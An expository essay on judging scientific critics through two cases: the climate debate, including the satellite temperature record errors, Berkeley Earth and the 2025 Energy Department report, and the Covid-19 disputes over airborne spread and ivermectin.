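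## Global warming: critics whose objections were tested

Critics of the consensus on global warming made objections that other scientists could check within a few years, whereas in 1930 nobody had instruments that could settle the argument over continental drift.

The consensus is that people have caused most of the warming since about 1950, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. How much harm the warming will do, and what governments should do about it, are separate questions.

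### The evidence that people are the cause

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Laboratory experiments have shown since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs some of that radiation, which slows the escape of heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts of heating per square metre. Its concentration has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 425.

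Thermometer measurements show that October 2026 was 1.80 ± 0.12 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average (Rohde, 2026, *October 2026 Temperature Update*). This overstates the long-term warming because a record El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, has raised this year's temperatures. The oceans have been gaining heat for decades, so they can't be the source of the long-term rise in air temperature.

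The upper atmosphere has cooled, whereas a brighter Sun would warm the air at every height. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, the layer that starts about 10 to 15 kilometres up, by helping it radiate heat to space. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted this cooling in 1967, before anyone had good measurements. Ozone loss also cools the lower stratosphere, so the clearest test is higher up, where ozone explains less of the cooling.

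Carbon isotopes point to fossil fuels as the source of the extra carbon dioxide. Plants absorb carbon-12 more readily than the heavier carbon-13, so coal and oil, which formed from ancient living things, contain a smaller share of carbon-13 than the air does. The share of carbon-13 in the air has been falling. Burning forests would also lower it, but living trees contain carbon-14, while the carbon-14 in fossil fuels decayed long ago. The share of carbon-14 in the air was falling too, until nuclear tests added more in the 1950s.

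Some of these support different steps of the same argument. The isotopes show that people added the carbon dioxide but not that it causes warming, so a mistake in the isotope evidence would break the argument even if the temperature records were perfect. But each step also has other support. For example, people emit about twice as much carbon dioxide as builds up in the air, which points to the same source without relying on isotopes.

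### The satellites that showed cooling

Since late 1978, weather satellites have measured microwaves from oxygen in the air, which get stronger as the air warms. John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville and Roy Spencer, then at NASA, used these measurements to build a temperature record for the lower atmosphere. From 1979 to 1995 it showed cooling of 0.05 °C per decade, while surface thermometers showed warming of 0.13 °C per decade. The mismatch was a serious objection because basic physics predicts slightly faster warming in the lower atmosphere than at the surface, as *Et Tu LT?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2005) explains.

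In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel of Remote Sensing Systems found that the satellites had been losing an average of about 1.2 kilometres of height a year. To isolate the lower atmosphere, Christy and Spencer multiplied the reading from nearly straight down by four and subtracted three times the reading from the sides. As a satellite falls, the sideways reading appears to warm by about 0.05 °C per decade, while the downward one hardly changes. The formula tripled this false warming and subtracted it, producing a false cooling of about 0.12 °C per decade. Without the error, the record showed warming of 0.07 °C per decade.

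In Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate*, Christy agreed that the orbital "effect is real", but said he had found three other errors that cancelled it and left a slight cooling. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth called this "totally ridiculous". The revised record in *MSU Tropospheric Temperatures* (Christy, Spencer and Braswell, 2000) showed warming of 0.06 °C per decade for 1979 to 1998, up from 0.03 °C. Corrections for the satellites' drift to different times of day, for sunlight heating the instruments, and for a faulty calibration on one satellite had removed most of the increase from the orbital correction.

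In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed that Christy and Spencer's time-of-day correction had the wrong sign. Trenberth had therefore been partly right to distrust Christy and Spencer's corrections. RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, reports that the two introduced the mistake in 1998, in response to Wentz and Schabel, and that Christy used the faulty record in testimony to the US Senate. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Which Satellite Temperature Time Series is More Accurate?* (2022), Christy and Spencer wrote that they were "grateful that they spotted the error", and raised their trend to 0.123 °C per decade.

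| Correction to Christy and Spencer's record | Who found the error | Change in trend (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite's drift to later times of day, 1995 | Christy and Spencer | −0.03 |
| Another satellite's drift, and false yearly cycles, 1996 | Christy and Spencer | +0.03 |
| Loss of height, 1998 | Wentz and Schabel | +0.10 to +0.12 |
| Time of day, instrument temperature and calibration, 2000 | Christy and Spencer | about −0.07 |
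| Wrong sign in the time-of-day correction, 2005 | Mears and Wentz | +0.035 |
| Rebuilt method, 2015 | Christy and Spencer | −0.026 |

The changes can't be added together because they cover different periods. But both errors that outsiders found had hidden warming, while Christy and Spencer's own corrections mostly reduced the warming trend. Birge's explanation for the speed-of-light measurements may apply here: honest researchers look hardest for errors when a result surprises them. Christy and Spencer's rivals may have the same habit. Mears and Wentz (2017), in *A Satellite-Derived Lower-Tropospheric Atmospheric Temperature Dataset Using an Optimized Adjustment*, raised their trend from 0.134 to 0.174 °C per decade, closer to what climate models predict.

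The stated margins of error were also too small. In 1998 Christy put the uncertainty in the trend at ±0.05 °C per decade, with 80% confidence, but the orbital error alone was more than twice that. Agreement with a different instrument was not a reliable check either. Christy had pointed out that weather balloons gave about the same trend as his satellites, but Schmidt reports that the match now seems to have been luck, partly because daytime balloon readings had a bias that also hid warming.

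Christy and Spencer were wrong that the air wasn't warming, and their own record now shows clear warming. Watts Up With That?'s *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for October, 2026* (2026) gives that month's temperature as 0.69 °C above the 1991–2020 average. But they seem to have been right that climate models warmed the lower atmosphere too fast. Spencer (2017), in *Comments on the New RSS Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset*, points out that the average model predicted warming of 0.27 °C per decade there, while his record showed 0.12 °C and his rivals' 0.17 °C.

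### A sceptic checks the thermometers

Other critics doubted the readings from thermometers on the ground. Cities are warmer than the countryside, so a weather station will record warming unrelated to carbon dioxide if a town grows around it. Anthony Watts, who founded the blog Watts Up With That?, organised volunteers to photograph American stations, and they found many beside car parks or air conditioners. Critics also distrusted the adjustments that climate scientists made to old records.

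Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, took these doubts seriously enough to start again from the raw data. He founded the Berkeley Earth project in 2010. Some of the money came from a charity of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. The team used about 39,000 weather stations, more than five times as many as earlier groups.

If a weather station moved from a town centre to an airport in 1960, its readings might drop by 1 °C. Earlier groups estimated such a drop and adjusted the record to remove it. Berkeley Earth instead split the record at the break and treated the halves as different stations, so nobody had to choose the size of the adjustment. It then combined all the pieces with a statistical method that gave less weight to unreliable ones.

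To test the effect of cities, the team compared all its stations with about 16,000 that were far from any town. The rural stations had warmed about as much as the rest. Badly placed American stations also showed about the same trend as better ones. A thermometer that always reads 2 °C too high because of a nearby car park still shows the right amount of change.

Berkeley Earth found that the land had warmed by about 0.9 °C since the 1950s, close to the earlier groups' estimates. In July 2012 Muller wrote in the *New York Times* that he was a converted sceptic and that "humans are almost entirely the cause" of the warming.

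Muller's change of mind is strong evidence that the warming is real, because he had expected to find faults and had the means to find them. His evidence for its cause was much weaker. His team looked for a curve that matched 250 years of temperatures, and found that carbon dioxide plus volcanic eruptions fitted best, while solar activity added almost nothing. But many things have risen steadily since 1750, and a good fit can't show which of them matters. The climate scientist Judith Curry, who had worked on the temperature record, declined to put her name to this analysis. The stratosphere and the isotopes are better evidence of the cause.

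Berkeley Earth also relied largely on the same thermometers as other groups, so it independently checked their methods but not the instruments. Satellite and ocean measurements provide a check on the instruments. Before the results came out, Watts had said he would accept them even if they proved him wrong. When they did, he objected to the team's methods and to its publicity before peer review.

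### How old projections turned out

Early climate model projections are now old enough to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed.

A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because the modellers misjudged future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming with the forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences. For example, a model might predict 0.3 °C of warming per decade if forcing grows by 0.6 watts per square metre. If forcing actually grows by 0.4 and the world warms by 0.2 °C, the prediction was 50% too high, but the model was right about how much warming a given amount of forcing produces.

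| Comparison | Matched observations | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature over time | 10 of 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming for a given forcing | 14 of 17 | 2 | 1 |

The best-known failure is a projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988. Critics have often pointed out that his middle scenario, which he called the most plausible, gave about 54% too much warming. But the scenario assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because it overestimated methane and the industrial gases called halocarbons. With that corrected, the model was still roughly a fifth too warm, which is within the margin of error.

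The first row is the relevant test for people who wanted to know how warm the world would get, because nobody could have corrected the forcing in advance. The second row is a fairer test of the physics, which the critics dispute. It also revealed that several models from the 1970s predicted the right temperature partly because two errors cancelled. They ignored the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which made them too warm, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them too cool.

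The projections scored 0.69 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Tetlock's political experts did worse than some rules about as simple as predicting no change. The early projections are especially impressive because in 1970 many scientists thought the world had been cooling.

The test had weaknesses. Three of the 17 projections were Hansen's scenarios from one model, and a projection counted as a match if its difference from observations was within the margin of error, which is wide when the period is short. Two of the four researchers who ran the test, Hausfather and Schmidt, work on climate records or models. But the team published its data and code, so a critic can repeat the scoring.

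### Where the 97% comes from

In 2013 John Cook and colleagues collected 11,944 summaries of papers that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers rated whether each summary accepted that people were causing the warming.

| Position in the summary | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Accepts, and says people cause most of it | 64 |
| Accepts, without saying how much | 922 |
| Implies it | 2,910 |
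| No position | 7,930 |
| Uncertain | 40 |
| Rejects or plays down the human role | 78 |

Of the 4,014 papers that took any position on human causation, 3,896 accepted or implied it, which gives the 97% figure. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers and again got 97%.

Critics objected that two-thirds of the papers took no position and that only 64 said people caused most of the warming. Leaving out the neutral papers is reasonable, since a study of polar bears need not discuss what causes warming. The objection about the 64 is stronger, because Spencer himself accepts that people cause some warming, so the 97% includes views that many sceptics share. Of the 73 papers that put a figure on the human share, 64 (88%) said it was most of the warming and nine said it was less than half, but this is a very small sample.

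Mark Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 for papers published since 2012. They found four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 and concluded that the consensus exceeded 99%. They counted neutral papers as not disagreeing, which raises the figure, but comparing the four with only the roughly 900 papers that took the accepted view still gives more than 99%.

These counts show that specialists rarely publish dissent. They don't measure the strength of the evidence, because a paper on crops that takes the cause of warming for granted adds nothing to the evidence for that cause, and a hundred such papers could be a form of herding. They also don't measure how sure scientists are, or what they think about the harm that warming will do. Surveys are a better measure of opinion. In a 2021 survey by Krista Myers and colleagues, 91% of Earth scientists said that people were mostly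 responsible for the warming, as did nearly 99% of those with the most expertise in climate. Journals published papers like Christy and Spencer's for decades, which we might not expect if herding explained all of this agreement.

### Where confidence should be lower

Scientists are much less sure how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will eventually cause. The usual measure is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from doubling the concentration. Doubling by itself would cause a little over 1 °C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change in ways that are hard to calculate.

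In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The top of that range still implies 60% more warming than the bottom. RealClimate (2019) praised the record of past projections but agreed that sensitivity leaves real uncertainty about the future. Air pollution makes sensitivity harder to estimate because it reflects sunlight and has hidden an uncertain amount of the warming so far.

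A scientist can be nearly certain that people caused most of the warming and still be unsure whether doubling carbon dioxide will warm the planet by 2.5 °C or 4 °C. Listeners should ask which claim she is making, especially since the climate specialists in Han and Dunning's tests were at least as confident as laypeople when they were wrong. Uncertainty about the amount of warming is also a poor argument for doing nothing, because the planet could warm by more or less than the best estimate.

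### The Energy Department's five critics

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by Christy, Spencer, Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that the economic damage is probably smaller than people believe. They also suggested that scientists might have underestimated the Sun's part in recent warming. Most of the dispute had therefore moved from whether the world is warming to how much it matters.

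The climate scientist Andrew Dessler and his colleagues answered the report with a 450-page review. Dessler (2026), in *The Fix is Still In*, says they found selective quotation, missing evidence and simple errors. In November 2026 he wrote that one of the five had told him about a revised version, and he urged the five to respond to criticism as authors do in peer review. Christy and Spencer did something similar in 2005, when they conceded their error in *Science*. Dessler also calls the report "fossil-fuel propaganda", which doesn't help an outsider judge it.

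The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their own assessment, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, in September 2025. More than 200 people and organisations responded to their request for information, according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*. The assessment concluded that no known natural cause can explain the warming, and that the evidence of harm to Americans is "beyond scientific dispute". The first conclusion has better support than the second, because scientists still dispute how large some of the harms are. The evidence for some harms, such as those from extreme heat, is strong.

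Between them, the five critics had real expertise, and Christy and Spencer had built one of the main temperature records. But five people picked by a government department can't show what researchers in a field generally think. A panel from the Academies is better evidence because it set out to report the findings of the wider research. An outsider who distrusts the Academies can still check the panel's main claims against Berkeley Earth or the satellite data.

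In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declared that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which gave it the legal basis to limit them. On 12 February 2026 it withdrew that finding and repealed the limits for vehicles, and in September it repealed most of the limits for power plants. States, cities and campaign groups sued. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal, quotes a July motion from the opponents. They told the court that the EPA had relied on the five critics' draft in its proposal but claimed not to in its final rule. They added that a federal judge had found that the Energy Department's group broke transparency laws, and that the group had since disbanded.

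Officials have kept using the report. Florida's government cited it in early 2026 to question the "so-called climate crisis" (Aton and Waldman, 2026, *Florida DOGE embraces Trump's disputed climate report*). In August a House committee chairman demanded documents from the Academies about bias in their review, according to Watts Up With That?'s *Comer Demands National Academy of Sciences Turn Over Withheld Documents* (2026). In September the government planned to amend the latest national climate assessment, and experts quoted in Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) questioned whether the change was needed or objective.

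The EPA reversed its 2009 position in 2026, even though the evidence that people are warming the planet had grown stronger. Anyone who relied on the agency's position to judge what scientists think would have had to change their mind when the agency reversed itself. Johansson (2026) reports in *GHG Standards Repeal* that neither lawsuit had produced a final decision by 8 December.

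## Covid-19: critics who were right about airborne spread and critics who were wrong about ivermectin

During the Covid-19 pandemic, an agency's position could be a poor guide to what specialists thought, as in the American dispute over greenhouse gases. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) denied that the virus was airborne, and the critics who disagreed turned out to be right. Other critics wrongly claimed that health agencies were ignoring a cheap cure, the anti-worm drug ivermectin. Both groups included qualified people with published evidence, so many outsiders found the two disputes hard to tell apart.

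### "NOT airborne"

In late March 2020 WHO posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media and called the opposite claim misinformation, as Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) recount in *How did we get here*. The epidemiologists who forecast that year's deaths gave ranges, but WHO's statement expressed no uncertainty. The accompanying press release, WHO's *Coronavirus* (2020), said that the droplets carrying the virus are too heavy to hang in the air. It also warned that people could catch the virus by breathing it in within a metre of a patient, which most readers would call catching it from the air.

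Hospital infection-control staff divided exhaled particles into two kinds. Droplets were supposed to fall to the ground within a metre or two, so keeping a distance and washing hands would protect people. Aerosols float, so people also need fresh air, and hospital staff need tight-fitting respirators. WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020) put the boundary between them at 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and cited its own 2014 guidance.

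Anyone with a physics textbook can check that boundary, because particles this small fall at a speed roughly proportional to the square of their diameter.

| Diameter (micrometres) | Time to fall 1.5 metres in still air |
|---|---|
| 5 | about half an hour |
| 10 | about 8 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 minute |
| 100 | about 5 seconds |

WHO's rule classed a particle 10 micrometres wide as a droplet, but such a particle can travel about 25 metres before it lands if the air in a room drifts at five centimetres a second. The boundary between particles that float and particles that drop is nearer 100 micrometres, as the American engineer William Wells worked out in 1934.

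Randall and colleagues traced the citations in official guidance to find where the 5-micrometre cutoff came from. In the 1930s and 1940s, researchers studying workplace dust found that only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres reach the deepest part of the lungs. Tuberculosis has to reach the deep lung to infect someone. By the 1960s it was the main disease that doctors accepted as airborne, and guideline writers seem to have confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. This is an inference, because Randall and colleagues found no document that makes the link explicitly. Some of them were also parties to the dispute over Covid-19. But the time particles take to fall doesn't depend on this history. Covid-19 can also start in the nose, so larger particles can infect people too.

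### Why close contact proved so little

The other inherited idea was that a disease which spreads mainly between people close together must spread by droplets. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace it to Charles Chapin, an American health official who argued in a 1910 book that infection through the air was very unlikely. He was fighting the old belief that foul air causes disease and wanted people to concentrate on infection by contact.

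But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, just as cigarette smoke is thickest beside the smoker. Spread at close range is about as likely if a virus travels in aerosols as if it travels in droplets, so it is little evidence for either. Doctors had already made this mistake with tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox, which they first classed as droplet diseases. They took about seventy years to reclassify measles and chickenpox.

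WHO also noted that investigators in China had reported no airborne transmission among 75,465 cases, and that some hospitals had found no trace of the virus in the air of patients' rooms. It pointed out, fairly, that a laboratory experiment in which the virus survived for three hours in the air had used a powerful machine, rather than a cough, to make the aerosol. None of this was strong evidence against airborne spread. Contact tracers can learn that two people were close together, but not whether the second inhaled the virus or a droplet landed in her eye. And according to Jimenez and colleagues, nobody had collected live measles or tuberculosis germs with the kind of air sampling that reviewers later demanded for Covid-19, though both diseases are known to be airborne.

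The case for flatly denying airborne spread therefore depended on the inherited rule. WHO noted that its advice agreed with guidelines in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. This agreement added little support if those guidelines used the same division into droplets and aerosols.

### One agency and several fields

WHO's own brief shows that health agencies had no consensus. It noted that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its European counterpart advised airborne precautions for all care of Covid-19 patients, with ordinary medical masks acceptable if respirators ran short. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) describes how Japanese officials accepted airborne spread early and acted on it.

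British scientists advising the government also disagreed with its infection-control guidance. Barry Jones, who chaired a coalition campaigning on airborne spread, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a group of government advisers had reported on 14 April 2020 that the virus probably spread by aerosol. He said the group had set the boundary between aerosols and larger droplets at 100 micrometres, and that nobody acted on its advice.

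Many hospital infection-control doctors shared WHO's view, so there was probably something like a consensus in their field. But how long a particle floats is a question for physicists and engineers, and few of them were in WHO's advisory group. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes the group as mostly clinicians with a background in hospital infections. Randall and colleagues add that it had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission. Nobody surveyed scientists across all the relevant fields in early 2020. Vickers's method of asking a broad range of scientists might have exposed the disagreement.

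### The appeal of July 2020

In July 2020 the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, with the support of 239 scientists. Morawska and Milton (2020) relied on several kinds of evidence:

- Measurements showed that people release particles small enough to float when they breathe, talk and cough.
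- In a Chinese restaurant, people at three tables caught the virus, and video showed no direct or indirect contact between the infected diner and the other tables.
- Researchers had studied a choir practice in Washington State, after which 52 of the 60 people who had sung with one infected member fell ill.
- Experiments showed that the virus stays infectious in particles smaller than 5 micrometres.

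These lines of evidence were largely independent, since a mistake about the restaurant couldn't have affected the laboratory measurements. Some were weak on their own. For example, the singers had shared snacks and stood close together, and several of the outbreak studies had not yet been peer-reviewed.

Morawska and Milton admitted that the evidence for airborne spread was incomplete, but pointed out that the evidence for droplets and contaminated surfaces was just as incomplete. They asked for more fresh air, better filters and less crowding, as well as handwashing and distancing. According to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, WHO answered that the evidence was unconvincing.

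WHO then changed its wording in small steps, most of which Jimenez and colleagues list.

| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
| July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible but unlikely |
| November 2020 | Recommends ventilation, without explaining why |
| April 2021 | Aerosols are important, but the word "airborne" doesn't appear |
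| December 2021 | One web page says the virus is airborne at short and long range |
| April 2024 | No size cut-off for any disease, and airborne spread can happen at any distance |

The CDC also hesitated. In September 2020 it posted guidance saying the virus spreads through the air, then removed it three days later. In May 2021 it acknowledged that inhaling aerosols was an important route of infection.

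The last step was WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens that transmit through the air* (2024). It replaced the terms "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles" of every size, which people either inhale or receive directly on the eyes, nose or mouth. Morawska and Milton sat on the panel, and Yuguo Li, who had studied the restaurant outbreak, co-chaired it. Panel members still disagreed about the science, and WHO put off any change to its infection-control guidance until more research was done. In *Airborne pathogens*, Greenhalgh, MacIntyre and colleagues (2024) complained that WHO and national agencies had for years denied or played down strong evidence of airborne spread.

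In March 2026, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* called the initial British guidance flawed because it did not consider how much the virus spread by aerosol. The inquiry recommended broadening the membership of the body that writes such guidance. In its *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it added that guidance should treat every plausible route of transmission as possible until there is enough evidence against it.

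The critics were right that the virus is airborne and that this matters a great deal. Many of them also say it spreads mainly through the air, which is probably true but harder to measure than whether airborne spread happens at all.

### A cure that shrank

Ivermectin is a valuable drug against parasitic worms, and hundreds of millions of people have taken it safely. In April 2020 a team in Melbourne reported that ivermectin had cut the amount of the virus's genetic material in infected monkey cells about 5,000-fold in two days. But pharmacologists soon calculated that halving the virus's growth in such cells required a concentration more than 35 times the highest that an approved dose produces in the blood.

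Small trials of ivermectin in Covid-19 patients reported large benefits. In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt posted a trial online in which the drug seemed to cut deaths by about 90%. In December Pierre Kory, an American intensive-care doctor, told a US Senate committee that ivermectin was effectively a "miracle drug". Other researchers combined the results of the small trials, a method called meta-analysis. In January 2021 a team led by Andrew Hill in Liverpool estimated that ivermectin cut deaths by 75%. Another team, led by Andrew Bryant in Newcastle, estimated 62%.

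Health agencies expressed more uncertainty about ivermectin than they had about airborne spread. In January 2021 the US National Institutes of Health moved from advising against ivermectin to advising neither for nor against it. In March WHO advised doctors to use it only in clinical trials because the evidence was very uncertain.

In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a student in London, found that parts of Elgazzar's paper were copied from other sources and that its data didn't match its text. Some patients in the data had died before the trial began, and others seemed to be duplicates. The website that hosted the paper withdrew it, although Elgazzar defended the work. His trial had accounted for more than a third of the difference in deaths in Hill's calculation. Without it, Bryant's estimate of the reduction in the risk of death fell from 62% to 49%.

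Supporters were right that the withdrawal didn't remove the whole effect. But researchers then found serious problems in other favourable trials. Hill's team retracted its analysis and repeated it without the trials most likely to be biased.

| Hill's analysis | Estimated effect of ivermectin on deaths |
|---|---|
| January 2021, six trials | 75% fewer |
| July 2021, eleven trials | 56% fewer |
| Revised, without the trials at high risk of bias | 10% fewer, with a range from 43% fewer to 42% more |

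Some of ivermectin's apparent benefit may have been real but unrelated to the virus. Doctors give steroids to patients with severe Covid-19, and steroids can make infection with a common tropical threadworm fatal. Ivermectin kills the worm. In 2022 Avi Bitterman and colleagues found that ivermectin cut deaths by about 75% in four trials from places where the worm is common. In eight trials from elsewhere, it cut deaths by 16%, which chance could explain. The comparison relies on few trials, so it suggests the explanation without proving it.

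### The large trials

Three large trials then tested ivermectin on people who were ill at home. In TOGETHER (Brazil) and ACTIV-6 (United States), neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug, but in PRINCIPLE (Britain) the patients knew whether they were taking it.

| Trial | People compared | Recovery with ivermectin | Serious outcomes, ivermectin against comparison group |
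|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER, 2022 | 1,358 | Not the main measure | 14.7% against 16.3% |
| ACTIV-6, usual trial dose, 2022 | 1,591 | 1 day faster | 1.2% against 1.2% |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose, 2023 | 1,206 | No faster | 0.8% against 0.3% |
| PRINCIPLE, 2024 | 5,413 | About 2 days faster | Odds about equal after adjustment |

In TOGETHER, a serious outcome was a hospital admission or more than six hours in emergency care, while in the other trials it was a hospital admission or death. TOGETHER's results were compatible with anything from a 30% reduction in risk to a 16% increase, so they didn't rule out a small benefit. But they made a benefit as large as those in the early trials very unlikely. In TOGETHER, 21 patients on ivermectin and 24 on the placebo died.

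PRINCIPLE is the trial that supporters of ivermectin can most reasonably cite. In it, 1.6% of patients on ivermectin and 4.4% of the others went to hospital or died, but the groups differed in other ways that affect risk. After the researchers adjusted for those differences, the odds ratio was 1.02, where 1 means no difference. Patients on ivermectin also reported recovering faster, which may partly reflect their expectations, since they knew they were taking the drug. The blinded American trials found a difference in recovery time of one day or none.

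Supporters objected that the doses were too low, but the second part of ACTIV-6 tested a 50% higher dose for six days instead of three, and patients still recovered no faster. The early claims were mostly about saving the lives of hospital patients. These trials didn't include such patients, so they don't strictly rule out a separate effect in the very ill. But the small trials were the only reason to expect one, and little of the effect they reported remained once Hill's team excluded the weakest trials.

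### What an outsider could have noticed

Goldman's advice to novices includes looking at credentials and track records, but credentials alone would not have separated the two groups of critics. Kory had treated many Covid-19 patients, and in May 2020 he had urged doctors, against official advice, to use steroids. A large British trial soon showed that a steroid cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. But one success is a short track record, and treating very ill people is a different skill from judging whether a trial is sound. Morawska's expertise fitted her question much more closely, because she had spent years measuring how far exhaled particles travel, a subject outside the field of WHO's advisers.

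The number of studies was also misleading. By 2021 supporters of ivermectin could point to dozens of trials and several meta-analyses. But the meta-analyses pooled many of the same trials, including Elgazzar's, so they were not separate confirmations. An outsider could have seen this by comparing the trials each meta-analysis included. The evidence for airborne spread, by contrast, came from particle physics, hospital records and outbreaks in different countries.

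The clearest difference between the two claims was how the evidence changed as the tests improved. The evidence for airborne spread grew, including cases of people infecting one another from separate quarantine hotel rooms, while the estimated benefit of ivermectin shrank each time researchers removed bad trials or ran larger ones. Such differences take time to appear, though. In January 2021 the evidence for ivermectin was still growing, and a sensible outsider might have taken it seriously.

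Suppose she had started with a 5% chance that ivermectin greatly reduced serious illness, because most drugs that stop a virus in a dish fail in patients. If she thought results as good as those of January 2021 were five times more likely if the drug worked than if it didn't, she should have raised her estimate to about 21%. That ratio is low for such dramatic results because small, unchecked trials often mislead. If TOGETHER's result was then fifty times less likely if the drug worked that well than if it didn't, she should have lowered her estimate to about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how she could have been right to take an interest in ivermectin in 2021 and to lose it in 2022.

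Like Morawska and Milton, supporters of ivermectin argued for acting as a precaution. They said the drug was cheap and safe, so there was no reason to wait, which was a reasonable argument at normal doses. But the consequences of being wrong were different. If the virus had not been airborne, opening windows would have wasted some heat without replacing other precautions such as hand washing. Giving every nurse a respirator was harder to justify, because respirators were scarce in the spring of 2020. Some people, however, took ivermectin instead of being vaccinated, or took concentrated versions made for livestock. In August 2021 the CDC reported that American pharmacies were filling about 88,000 ivermectin prescriptions a week, compared with 3,600 before the pandemic, and that calls to poison centres about the drug had risen fivefold.
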